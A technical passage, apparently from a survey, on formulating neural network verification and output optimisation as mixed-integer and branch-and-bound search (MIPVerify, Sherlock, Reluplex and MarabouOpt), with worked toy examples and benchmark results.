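The encoding is correct whenever the unit's input lies between l and u, but a wide range makes the relaxation weak. In Fang and Serra's example, a unit with u = 1000 outputs 1. Setting a = 0.001 satisfies the relaxed constraint y ≤ u·a, so the switch can look almost off even though the unit is active. If many switches look like this, the solver has little information for choosing which one to split on. Optimisation researchers call l and u "big-M" values, after the large constant M that older formulations used instead.

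Interval arithmetic gets these bounds with the least computation. It bounds a weighted sum from above by adding up the largest value each term can take. In the toy network y1 lies between 0 and 1 and y2 between 0 and 0.5, so 2·y1 − 3·y2 is at most 2·1 − 3·0 = 2. This ignores that both units depend on the same x, and the error builds up from layer to layer. The big-M values can grow exponentially with depth, according to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026).

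A slower method maximises and minimises each unit's input over the relaxed constraints of the earlier layers, which takes two LPs per unit. For the toy output, it gives an upper bound of 1.5. Solving a full MIP for each unit would give the exact value, here 1, but each MIP can be as hard as the original problem.

MIPVerify, the tool that Tjeng and colleagues built, uses a method they call progressive bound tightening. It starts with interval arithmetic, which is faster, and uses the LP only where tighter bounds could still help. Suppose the toy output fed another ReLU, whose input was f(x) − 2.5. Interval arithmetic shows that this input is at most −0.5, so the unit is always inactive and the LP is not needed. If the input were f(x) − 1.75, interval arithmetic would allow values up to 0.25, but the LP would lower that limit to −0.25 and remove the switch. If it were f(x) − 1.2, even the LP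 would allow values up to 0.3, and the unit would keep a switch it does not need, since its input never exceeds −0.2. The extra switch adds solving time but does not affect the answer.

MIPVerify never uses an LP on the first layer, where interval arithmetic is already exact because the pixels vary independently. At the output layer, it can leave out of the program any label that can never win because its highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score.

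### What each part of MIPVerify contributes

In the 2019 version of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured the effect. They again tested whether any change of up to 0.1 per pixel alters the label of an MNIST image, using a network with 4,804 ReLUs.

| Version | Finding bounds | Solving | Total per image | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 0% |
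| LPs for every bound | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 0% |
| Bounds for all possible images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 0.5% |
| Same M on both sides of 0 | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 3% |

Progressive tightening saves about half the time. The other two features matter far more.

One of them is to compute l and u only for the inputs that the problem allows. In the third row of the table, the bounds had to hold for every possible image, and the limit of 0.1 per pixel was applied only after they were computed. Those bounds can be reused for every image in the test set, so the table leaves out the 3,593 seconds spent computing them once. Even without that time, the average total rose to 58 seconds.

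In the toy minimum-perturbation problem, a smaller input region gives a tighter bound. Suppose an attack has found the failure at x = 0.5. The nearest failure is then at most 0.5 away, so the solver can restrict x to [−0.5, 0.5]. In that region the second unit's input is never positive, so its switch disappears. The first unit's triangle shrinks to y1 ≤ (x + 0.5)/2, so y1 can reach 0.4 only if x is at least 0.3. This raises the bound at the root from 0 to 0.3.

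The other feature is separate values for l and u. Several earlier encodings used −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For the second toy unit, whose range is −1.5 to 0.5, M would be 1.5, and the relaxation would allow an output of 1 at x = 1, where the real unit gives 0.5. Most of the extra time in the last row went into finding bounds, probably because loose relaxations in early layers make later units look unstable, which leads to more and harder LPs.

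Tjeng and colleagues used this experiment to estimate MIPVerify's advantage over the four earlier MIP verifiers they considered, because none of the four had public code. They compared MIPVerify more directly with Katz and colleagues' Reluplex, which needs a series of queries to find a minimum perturbation. On small MNIST networks with the l-infinity distance, MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster. The Reluplex times came from an earlier paper by other researchers, so the hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 100 or more. Strong and colleagues later compared MIPVerify with their MarabouOpt.

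### Tightening from the output side, and how far to go

A failure constraint can also narrow the units' ranges. In *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Grimstad and Andersson pass limits on the input forwards through the network and limits on the output backwards. With this method, the toy minimum-perturbation problem needs no splitting. Since 2·y1 − 3·y2 must be at least 0.8 and y2 is never negative, y1 must be at least 0.4. The first unit is therefore active at every failing input, and with its switch fixed at 1, the first LP gives the exact answer, 0.4. Output optimisation has no failure constraint, but once there is an incumbent, the solver can require the output to beat it.

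Tighter bounds are not always worth the extra computing time. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of bounds on MNIST networks: simple layer-by-layer estimates, LP bounds and bounds from full MIPs. The LP bounds took much less time to compute than the MIP bounds and were usually close to them, although the gap between the two bounds grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, which occurred in a network with ten hidden layers, an LP bound was twice the size of the MIP bound.

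Badilla and colleagues then used each kind of bound to search for the worst misclassification near an image. MIP bounds let the solver finish the most problems completely, but LP bounds did better overall at getting the optimality gap below 1%. The simple estimate was enough on shallow networks, and MIP bounds were best on the deepest ones. These comparisons favour MIP bounds because they leave out the time spent computing the bounds. Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a rule of thumb and suggest trying quicker methods of computing bounds in the first layers and slower ones in the last.

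### Why unstable ReLUs predict the cost

The number of switches depends on the number of unstable units, and even a large network can have few of these. Tjeng and colleagues recorded the average number of unstable units for five MNIST networks, again with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Three of the networks had undergone certified training, which minimises a proved upper bound on the network's worst-case loss.

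| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

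The first two networks have the same architecture, yet the second took almost 40 times as long. The slowest of the five networks has 500 ReLUs, about a hundredth as many as the large convolutional network. The two have similar numbers of unstable ReLUs, but MIPVerify could not rule out any labels in advance for the slower one.

The number of unstable units is still only a rough guide to solving time. A residual network for CIFAR-10 had 107,496 ReLUs, of which 1,906 were unstable, yet the solver averaged only 15 seconds per image. The number of inputs also matters. Five ReLUs in one layer have 32 on-off patterns, but Fang and Serra note that at most 16 of them can occur when the network has two inputs. The solver can drop a branch as soon as its pattern becomes impossible, so networks with few inputs tend to be easier.

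An engineer who is free to change the network can make the problem easier. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero in the 500-unit network. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on ordinary test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Plate and colleagues removed or merged units that were almost always in one state or that switched together. On a chemical-plant design problem containing three networks, this cut the solving time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. In both cases the optimum is for the altered network, and the engineer can't use it to prove anything about the original without also bounding the difference between the two.

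### Sherlock: climbing first, then checking

A single MIP has to find the best input and prove that no other input is better. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, expected this to be slow and separated the two jobs. Their tool, Sherlock, finds the largest output as follows:

1. Start from some input in the region.
2. Compute the gradient there, and use an LP to find the best input in the cell that shares the current pattern of active and inactive units. Repeat from the new input until the output stops improving. Call the value reached v.
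3. Ask a MIP solver, with no objective, whether any input in the region reaches v + δ, where δ is the chosen tolerance.
4. If one does, return to step 2 from that input. If none does, the maximum lies between v and v + δ.

With δ = 0.001, a search of the toy network that starts at x = 0.7 begins with an output of 0.8. The output falls as x increases across this cell, which runs from 0.5 to 1, so the LP moves to x = 0.5, where the output is 1. The MIP solver then proves that no input reaches 1.001, which ends the search after one check. A start at x = −0.5 needs two checks because the gradient there is zero. The first is for an output of at least 0.001 and might return x = 0.1. The climb from there reaches x = 0.5, and the second check proves that no input reaches 1.001.

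This is the gamble described earlier for bisection, with the query placed just above the best value found. Each round is guaranteed to gain only δ, so going from 0 to 1 could take about 1,000 checks, compared with about ten for bisection. In practice, the climbs usually gain far more. On the random networks that Dutta and colleagues tested, the average number of iterations ranged from 2 to 24, depending on the type of network, although one network needed 407.

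Sherlock was faster than Reluplex run inside a bisection loop on two trained networks, even though Sherlock worked to a tolerance of 0.001 and Reluplex to only 0.01. On the network with one layer of 200 units, Sherlock took 2.4 seconds and Reluplex nearly 14 minutes. On the network with six layers of 250 units, Sherlock took just under 10 minutes and Reluplex did not finish in an hour. Neither tool solved any of the 100 random networks that had five layers of 50 units and half of their weights set to zero.

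Some of Reluplex's failures were software errors in a prototype. On one type of random network, Reluplex solved only 12 of 100 and Sherlock solved 64, but Sherlock had failed on 8 of those 12. The comparison also cannot show how much the climbing contributes, because the tools use different solvers as well as different search strategies. A fairer test of the idea would have included the time to solve one MIP with an objective, which Dutta and colleagues did not measure. Huchette and colleagues describe a related use of local search, which is to give a MIP solver a good incumbent at the start.

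### Tighter formulations

The triangle is the best relaxation of a ReLU if you know only the range of its input. But that input is a weighted sum, and each term has its own range. Take y = max(0, p + q), where p and q each lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the triangle allows y to be as large as (p + q + 2)/2. At p = 1 and q = −1, this bound is 1, but the real output is 0. The inequality y ≤ q + 1 removes this false solution, and it always holds for the real output because p ≤ 1 and q ≥ −1.

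A unit with many inputs has a very large number of such inequalities. The literature has three main ways of dealing with them:

- Cutting planes add only the inequalities that the current relaxed solution breaks, as the search goes on.
- An extended formulation makes two copies of the unit's inputs, one for the active case and one for the inactive case. This gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single unit, but the number of variables now grows with the number of connections in the network.
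- Partition-based formulations split the weighted sum into a few groups and copy only the group totals. Their size and tightness lie between those of the standard encoding and the extended one.

Huchette and colleagues report that the extended formulation often performs worse in practice than its tightness would suggest. Each LP is larger, and combining the tightest relaxation of each unit does not give the tightest relaxation of the whole network.

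The four inequalities are still the usual choice nine years after MIPVerify and Sherlock first appeared. In October 2026, Fang and Serra recommended an equivalent version and wrote that no practical formulation yet offered a decisive improvement. They cited work from 2026 that generalises the partition-based approach. Packages such as OMLT and Gurobi Machine Learning now generate the constraints automatically from a trained network.

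Many solvers also accept rules of the form "if a = 0, then y ≤ 0" and work out the constants themselves. Fang and Serra find this convenient, because a big-M value that is too small makes the program wrong and one that is too large causes numerical trouble. But Grimstad and Andersson warned in 2019 that such rules tend to produce problems that are very hard to solve. An engineer who already has good values for l and u is probably better off supplying them.

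Some recent work concerns how training affects the later optimisation. Plate and colleagues report that penalising large weights tends to produce more stable units and smaller big-M values, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, can make the optimisation harder. They also describe a 2026 method by Tsay that penalises the looseness of the relaxation directly.

Plate and colleagues still find that even the best solvers can handle only fairly small networks with a few hidden layers. MIPVerify produced results on a network of more than 100,000 ReLUs, but probably because the input regions were small. Its queries on that network allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255, and fewer than 2% of the units were unstable. Someone who optimises a chemical plant or a power grid through a network usually has to search the whole operating range, where far more units are unstable.

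## Changing a verifier's search so that it returns an optimum

A MIP solver is built to optimise. Most neural network verifiers are designed to return a verdict, but many run a similar search, and modest changes make that search return an optimum. Strong and colleagues worked out the changes for each main class of verifier and implemented them in one tool, Marabou, to produce MarabouOpt.

### Verification as branch and bound

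A verifier needs only modest changes to return an optimum, because a yes-or-no query is a special case of optimisation. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2018) showed this by describing earlier verifiers as versions of one branch-and-bound algorithm.

Their algorithm finds a network's smallest output. Changing it to find the largest gives the branch and bound already described for the toy network. The incumbent starts at minus infinity, and the search tries to improve it by running the network on an input from each part.

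A branch-and-bound optimiser can check whether any input reaches a threshold d by starting with d as its incumbent. It then discards every part of the search space whose bound is below d. It doesn't have to calculate the bound, because a simpler test of whether the relaxed constraints allow an output of d is enough. It can also stop at the first actual input that reaches d. A verifier of this kind is a branch-and-bound optimiser with these two shortcuts, and making it optimise means removing them.

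Bunel and colleagues describe any such search by three choices: which subproblem to take next, how to split it, and how to bound the parts. They improved on the choices in two early verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, and reported a speedup of almost two orders of magnitude over earlier tools. Ideas already standard in optimisation evidently made verifiers much faster.

### Tools that compute the whole output set

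Instead of searching, exact reachability tools such as ExactReach and NNV pass the input region through the network layer by layer to compute the exact set of possible outputs. If the network uses ReLUs and the input region is a polytope (a shape bounded by linear inequalities), this set is a union of polytopes. The property holds if every polytope in the union lies inside the acceptable set Y. If Y has m linear constraints, checking k polytopes takes km LPs, one for each constraint on each polytope.

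Output optimisation needs only one LP per polytope. Call the polytopes P1 to Pk. The tool maximises c·y over each of them and keeps the largest result:

max of c·f(x) over X = the largest, over i = 1 to k, of (max of c·y over Pi).

Strong and colleagues point out that optimising may therefore take less work than verifying. If Y has the single constraint c·y ≤ d, the two tasks are nearly identical. The containment test already finds the maximum of c·y over each polytope to compare it with d, and an optimiser only has to keep that maximum.

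The toy network has three cells. The first outputs only 0, the second outputs values from 0 to 1, and the third outputs values from 0.5 to 1. The three maxima are 0, 1 and 1, so the overall maximum is 1.

The output set alone does not show which input produces the maximum or how close a failure is to x0. To find either, the tool must also record which piece of the input region leads to each output polytope, which only some tools do. A tool with this record can trace the failing outputs back to their inputs and find the one nearest x0 in each piece. In the toy problem with x0 = 0 and a failure level of 0.8, the failing inputs form two pieces, from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.7. Their nearest points to x0 are 0.4 and 0.5, so the minimum perturbation is 0.4.

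The drawback is that k can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and this method computes every polytope, including the many that come nowhere near the maximum.

### Tools that search

A search can skip most of those pieces. Strong and colleagues give one general algorithm for search-based verification and another for search-based optimisation. Both work through a list of states. Each state is a part of the problem, such as all inputs for which certain ReLUs are active and others are inactive.

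| Step | Verifying | Optimising |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One state, the whole problem | The same state, and no incumbent |
| Examine the next state | Is the property violated here? | What is the optimum here? |
| Nothing useful in the state | "Holds": drop it | "Worse than the incumbent": drop it |
| No conclusion | "Unknown": split it and add the parts to the list | "Unknown": do the same |
| Solution found | "Violated": return the counterexample and stop | "Optimal": store it if it beats the incumbent, then go on |
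| List empty | The property holds | Return the incumbent |

Most of the algorithm stays the same. The main change is that a counterexample no longer ends the search but becomes an incumbent, which helps the search discard other states. "Optimal" means that the search has found the best value in one state, and the best value overall is certain only when the list of states is empty. If the list empties before the search finds an incumbent, the problem has no solution, for example because no input in the region fails.

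The optimiser usually examines a state by solving a relaxation. If the relaxed optimum is below the incumbent, the state is worse than the incumbent. If a real input achieves the relaxed optimum, the state is solved. Otherwise, the result is "unknown". ReluVal and Neurify approximate the set of outputs that each state can produce, so a converted version would maximise the objective over that approximate set. Reluplex solves an LP at each state, so a converted version would add an objective to the LP. A verifier that encodes the whole network as a MIP also needs only an objective.

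The search is guaranteed to end only if the examination stops returning "unknown" after enough splits of a state. An incomplete tool that never splits states lacks this guarantee, but maximising over its approximate output set still gives a valid upper bound. Strong and colleagues suggest giving such bounds to an optimiser as extra constraints before running it.

### How Reluplex answers a query

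Marabou implements Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm, which extends the simplex method for LPs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and adjusts these values until all the linear constraints hold or it proves that they cannot. Reluplex gives each ReLU an input variable x and an output variable, and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(0, x). It first repairs violated linear constraints, then any ReLU whose output is wrong. Repairing a ReLU may violate linear constraints again.

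Suppose the query is whether the toy network, 2a − 3b, can reach 0.8, and the trial values start at x = 0, where the output is 0. Reluplex raises a to 0.4, which brings the output to 0.8. The first unit's input is still 0, which does not match its output of 0.4, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.4 as well, making x = 0.4. The second unit's input is then −0.1 and its output is correctly 0. Every constraint now holds, so the search has found a counterexample without splitting.

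Sometimes one repair keeps undoing another. For the output to reach 1.2, a must rise to 0.6. Then x becomes 0.6 and b becomes 0.1, which lowers the output to 0.9. Now a must rise to 0.75, which raises x to 0.75 and b to 0.25, and the output falls again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches five, a limit Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. One branch makes the unit active by raising the lower bound on its input to 0, and the other makes it inactive by lowering the upper bound to 0. If the first toy unit is inactive, the output cannot exceed 0. If it is active, the output cannot exceed 1. Simplex finds that neither branch allows an output of 1.2, which proves that the network never reaches it.

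Two further techniques keep the search tree small. Reluplex narrows the variables' bounds during the search, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the narrower bounds to determine the states of the rest. It also traces the cause of each contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused one, the search undoes the last three splits at once instead of working back through them. When Reluplex proved one ACAS Xu property for 41 networks of 300 ReLUs each, the deepest chain of splits averaged 47, but the search still needed about 1.5 million splits in total.

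### From Reluplex to MarabouOpt

Simplex normally has two phases. Phase one finds values that satisfy the constraints, and phase two improves them until the objective is as good as possible. Katz and colleagues left out phase two because a verifier can reach a verdict without it. An optimiser needs phase two because it has to find the largest value each branch allows, here 0 and 1, rather than only show that neither branch allows 1.2.

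At each node of its search tree, MarabouOpt maximises the objective subject to these constraints:

- The input lies in the region X.
- Each layer's weighted sums are correct.
- For an active ReLU the output equals the input, and for an inactive one the output is 0.
- For an undecided ReLU with input x and output z, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x.
- Every variable stays within its current lower and upper bounds.

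This is Reluplex's looser relaxation, with a flat ceiling in place of the triangle's sloping edge.

If the LP has no solution, or its value is no better than the incumbent, MarabouOpt drops the node. Otherwise it checks whether the LP's solution matches what the network actually computes, either by running the network on the LP's input or by checking every ReLU. If it does, the LP's value is the best in that branch and becomes the new incumbent. If not, MarabouOpt splits on an undecided ReLU.

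On the toy network, the bounds are a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 0.5. The root LP sets a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a value of 2, and it might return x = 0.5. The real network outputs only 1 there, so the search splits on the first unit. As with the triangle relaxation, the active branch gives 1 and the inactive branch gives 0, and the real network achieves the 1. The list is now empty, so the search has proved that the maximum is 1 after solving two LPs beyond the root.

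Even in this example, the choice of which ReLU to split first affects how many LPs the search solves. If it splits on the second unit first, both branches still have a value of 2, because a is not yet forced to be small. The search must then split both branches again, and it solves seven LPs instead of three. Tightening the bounds after the first split brings the total back to three. If the second unit is active, x is at least 0.5, so the first unit must be active too, and the LP gives 1. If the second unit is inactive, x is at most 0.5, so a is at most 0.5, and the branch cannot beat 1. Bunel and colleagues recommended recomputing all the bounds after each split, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes tightening after a split as part of the usual method.

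Strong and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with a slightly larger tree. The search splits twice and reaches a node where the LP's solution is a real computation with value 9, so 9 becomes the incumbent. The LP at the next node has a value of 7. Since this is less than 9, the search drops the node without checking whether any real input achieves 7. The last node has no solution, so the maximum is 9. A verifier with a threshold of 8 would have stopped at the first of these three nodes.

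For the minimum adversarial perturbation, the LP includes the failure constraint and minimises the distance from x0. The search now drops nodes whose value is too large. On the toy problem, the search takes the same steps as the MIP version.

MarabouOpt must finish because each split fixes another ReLU. At a leaf of the tree every ReLU is fixed, so none is relaxed and the LP gives the exact optimum there.

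If time runs out first, MarabouOpt reports only a timeout, which discards what the search has learned about the maximum. Once such a search has found a real solution, the value of the best one so far, called the incumbent, is a lower bound on the maximum. The highest LP value among the unfinished nodes, or the incumbent if that is higher, is an upper bound. A converted verifier could report both bounds, as MIP solvers do.

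### What one search saves over many queries

Optimising inside the verifier is still hard near the answer, because the search can finish only when it has brought the bound in every branch down to the incumbent, which is 1 in the toy problem. If the search splits on the same ReLUs in the same order, this takes at least as much splitting as proving that the output stays below 1.0001. But the integrated search does this work only once, while bisection would make several queries close to 1.

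The search also never needs to revisit a branch it has dropped. The incumbent only rises, so a branch that could not beat an incumbent of 0.9 cannot beat one of 1. Bisection cannot always reuse its earlier pruning, because its threshold also moves down.

However, an integrated search depends on finding a good incumbent early. With an incumbent of 0, it must split every branch whose bound is above 0 and whose value it cannot yet determine. A verifier with a threshold of 1.125 would drop many of those branches immediately. Running an attack first can supply a better incumbent, just as it can narrow the first interval in bisection.

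### How this differs from a MIP solver

MarabouOpt and a MIP solver run the same kind of search. Setting a ReLU's 0/1 switch to 1 in a MIP has the same effect as making the ReLU active in Reluplex. Both solve an LP at each node and drop nodes that cannot beat the incumbent. The MIP solver does its searching within a general-purpose package, although Strong and colleagues classify MIP verifiers as "optimization" and Reluplex as "search with optimization".

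The two differ in details that can change the running time enormously. The standard MIP encoding gives the triangle relaxation, whose value at the root of the toy problem is 1.5, compared with 2 for Reluplex's relaxation. If the toy network were one branch of a larger problem with an incumbent of 1.7, the triangle relaxation would rule out the branch with one LP, while Reluplex would have to split it. However, Reluplex's LPs are simpler, because simplex handles an upper bound on a single variable more easily than a constraint that links two.

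MIPVerify tightens the bounds on each ReLU's input before the search begins. Marabou modifies this step to tighten the bounds on each ReLU's output as well. Marabou also uses symbolic bounds, which track how each unit depends on the network's inputs and so lose less precision than interval arithmetic. A MIP solver can add cutting planes during the search, but MarabouOpt's LP contains none.

A MIP solver chooses its splits by rules that apply to any 0/1 variable, but a verifier's rules can use the structure of the network. For example, it can split on the earliest undecided ReLU, or on the one whose output in the LP's solution is furthest from the ReLU of its input. Strong and colleagues expected better choices of this kind to improve MarabouOpt by making its search tree shallower.

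The last difference is that Gurobi is a highly optimised commercial product, while MarabouOpt is a research extension of Marabou. Marabou could use several processors at once, but Strong and colleagues had not yet combined this with optimisation.

### Optimisation modulo theories

Another way to optimise is to use a logic solver. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a SAT solver with a procedure for another kind of constraint, such as linear arithmetic. A ReLU with input x and output y is easy to express as two cases: either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0. The SAT solver chooses between the two cases, and the arithmetic procedure checks whether the choices made so far are consistent.

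Optimisation modulo theories (OMT) adds an objective to satisfiability modulo theories. A simple version finds a solution, requires the next one to be better, and repeats until no solution remains. The OMT solvers νZ and OptiMathSAT can handle the non-convex problems that ReLU networks produce, but Strong and colleagues did not include them in their experiments. They noted that these solvers use exact arithmetic, and that earlier work had reported poor scaling compared with floating-point methods.

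Exact arithmetic is slow because the numerators and denominators of fractions can become very long after many steps. Adding 1/7 and 1/11, for example, already gives 18/77. Katz and colleagues wrote that Reluplex may need millions of simplex steps on a large network, each with many multiplications and divisions, and that exact computation is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point. They therefore used floating-point numbers and checked the rounding error regularly, so the verdict is not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

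Katz and colleagues based their case against exact solvers on eight queries on two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Each query tested whether some output could reach a given value, and in all eight it could. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. Of the four SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Katz and colleagues blamed both exact arithmetic and the lack of built-in support for ReLUs, but the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic, solved three queries in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five, so faster arithmetic alone was not enough.

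The experiment also used ordinary SMT solvers, not optimising ones. An optimising solver would probably do no better on the same encoding, since it must also prove that no better solution exists. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), Ehlers likewise found that modern SMT solvers struggled with a direct encoding.

Ehlers's own verifier, Planet, keeps the SAT solver but adds an LP solver, which checks before each new choice whether the triangle relaxation still allows a solution. If it does not, the SAT solver records a combination of choices to avoid. The method of Strong and colleagues could turn Planet into an optimiser by giving its LP an objective and continuing the search after the first solution.

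Optimisation modulo theories can also use floating-point numbers instead of exact reals. *Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories* (2024) cites work on this by Trentin and Sebastiani. Floating-point optimisation could suit networks that run in rounded arithmetic, but it would not necessarily be faster.

### The order in which a search explores its tree

Recent research has looked closely at which node a verifier should examine next. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, start from the observation that a plain search takes nodes in the order in which it created them. Their tool, ABONN, first visits the nodes that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It gives each undecided node the score

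λ·(depth ÷ number of ReLUs) + (1 − λ)·(how far the node's bound is on the failing side, as a share of the worst such bound),

with λ = 0.5. Deeper nodes score higher because they have fewer relaxed ReLUs, so an apparent failure there is more likely to be real. ABONN then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which favours high scores but also gives some attention to branches it has rarely visited.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* uses the same score in a tool called Oliva. One version always takes the node with the highest score, while the other chooses at random fairly often at first and less often as the search goes on.

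On CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN and Oliva both solved many more problems than a plain search. ABONN solved 248 of 336 problems within 1,000 seconds each, compared with 76 for the plain search and 110 for α,β-CROWN. The greedy version of Oliva solved 377 of 512, compared with 115 for the plain search and 176 for α,β-CROWN. On the smaller MNIST networks, ABONN solved slightly fewer problems than the plain search.

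The gains came mainly from problems that had a counterexample. When the property held, Oliva took about as long as the plain search because it still had to close every branch. ABONN was also faster on some true properties of one CIFAR-10 network, which surprised Fukuda and colleagues. They suspected that the new order had led their splitting rule to choose better ReLUs.

None of these experiments measured optimisation, where a good search order should help less. An optimiser must always close the whole tree to prove that nothing beats its incumbent. With a fixed splitting rule, it must split every node whose bound is above the true maximum and whose LP solution is infeasible for the original problem, whatever the order. A good order helps only by finding a strong incumbent early, so that the optimiser splits fewer nodes whose bounds are below the maximum.

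The standard way to avoid that waste in optimisation is to split the node with the highest bound first. Until the search has proved the maximum, at least one open node has a bound at or above it, so this rule never splits a node whose bound is below the maximum. Oliva's greedy order is probably close to this rule on large networks. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, which has 6,244 ReLUs, 100 extra levels of depth add only 0.008 to a node's score, while the part that depends on the bound can add up to 0.5.

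A later comparison shows how much the goal matters. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, tested Oliva, α,β-CROWN and two versions of their own tool, BMiner, on 500 problems. These are the totals over their five networks:

| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
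| BMiner, doubling steps | 366 | 8 | 126 |
| BMiner, estimated steps | 373 | 12 | 115 |

Oliva found by far the most counterexamples and proved the fewest properties. For an optimiser, the number of proofs is probably a better guide than the number of counterexamples, since every optimisation ends with a proof. The overall ranking of Oliva and α,β-CROWN is also the reverse of the earlier one, so it depends heavily on the choice of problems.

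BMiner saves time on the proofs themselves. Each split along a search path usually improves the bound, until the verifier can close the branch. Instead of computing a bound after every split, as an ordinary search does, BMiner fixes several ReLUs at once and computes a bound at the deeper node. If that bound is good enough, it works back to the shallowest node on the path that it can still close, and adds the branches it skipped to its list. One version doubles the length of its jumps, and the other estimates the right depth from how quickly the bound has improved. Compared with α,β-CROWN, the first version cut the average time by about 4% and the second by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. When an estimate overshoots, the extra work can make BMiner slower, by 16.7% in the worst case that Ren and colleagues recorded.

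This idea should carry over to optimisation better than the search for likely counterexamples does. The optimiser would look for the depth at which a branch's bound falls to the incumbent instead of to a fixed threshold. As the incumbent rises, that depth can only become shallower. Closed branches stay closed, although the search may have gone deeper into some of them than the final incumbent required.

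## Bisection, integrated search and mixed-integer programming on the same 785 queries

Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MarabouBin, which runs Marabou inside a bisection loop, and with the mixed-integer optimiser MIPVerify. The comparison with MarabouBin is more informative, because MarabouOpt and MarabouBin share a verifier and differ mainly in how they reach the optimum.

All three tools attempted the same 785 optimisation problems. Strong and colleagues call each one a query, although bisection needs many yes-or-no queries to solve a single problem.

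### The networks and the problems

The ACAS Xu family consists of 45 networks, each with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. Each output is the predicted cost of one advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest cost. For the output problems, Strong and colleagues took the input regions of four properties from Katz and colleagues and maximised the cost of the expected advisory minus the cost of a wrong one. A positive maximum means that the network gives the wrong advisory a lower cost than the expected one somewhere in the region. Pairing each of the four regions with each of the 45 networks gives 180 problems.

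In another 225 ACAS Xu problems, the goal is to find the smallest perturbation that causes a failure. These problems use the input region and failure condition of one of those properties, and the perturbation is the distance a single input moves from the centre of the region. Each network has one problem for each of its five inputs.

The three TinyTaxiNet networks, with 32, 64 and 128 ReLUs, estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a greyscale image of 16 by 8 pixels. The task is to find the largest sideways distance from the centre line that a network can predict when every pixel may change by up to 0.016, 0.04 or 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. Strong and colleagues set 60 such problems per network, 180 in all.

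The task in the last 200 problems is to find the smallest l-infinity change that makes a network classify an MNIST digit as a chosen wrong digit, if a change of at most 0.05 per pixel can do so. The four networks are narrow and unusually deep. Two have 10 layers, with 10 or 20 ReLUs per layer, and two have 20 layers, with 20 or 40 per layer, so the largest has 800 ReLUs.

### The settings

Each run had one processor, 8 GB of memory and two hours of processor time.

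MarabouBin stopped when its interval was narrower than 0.0001. In an output problem, it first queried the verifier until it had an upper bound, then bisected. In a perturbation problem, it already had both ends of the interval, so it started at the midpoint. For MNIST, this means a first query at radius 0.025 and nine queries in total.

Strong and colleagues chose not to check the full region for a failure first, because they expected most problems to have a solution and the full region to be very slow to check. As a result, when no failure exists, MarabouBin must prove safety at 0.025, 0.0375 and so on, almost to the edge, before it reports that the problem has no solution. Even then, it has not checked the last 0.0001.

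For the bound tightening before the search, Strong and colleagues limited each small optimisation problem to 1 second for MarabouOpt and MIPVerify and to 0.5 seconds for MarabouBin. They chose these limits by trying several values for each tool on a subset of the test problems. A shorter limit suits MarabouBin, presumably because it repeats this preprocessing for every query.

### How many problems each tool solved

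| Problems | MIPVerify | MarabouBin (bisection) | MarabouOpt (integrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perturbation (200) | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu perturbation (225) | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| TinyTaxiNet output (180) | 180 | 120 | 126 |
| ACAS Xu output (180) | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| All (785) | 469 | 354 | 411 |

Integrated search beat bisection on three of the four sets but lost on MNIST. Overall, MarabouOpt solved 82 problems that MarabouBin did not, and MarabouBin solved 25 that MarabouOpt did not. At least 15 of those 25 were MNIST problems.

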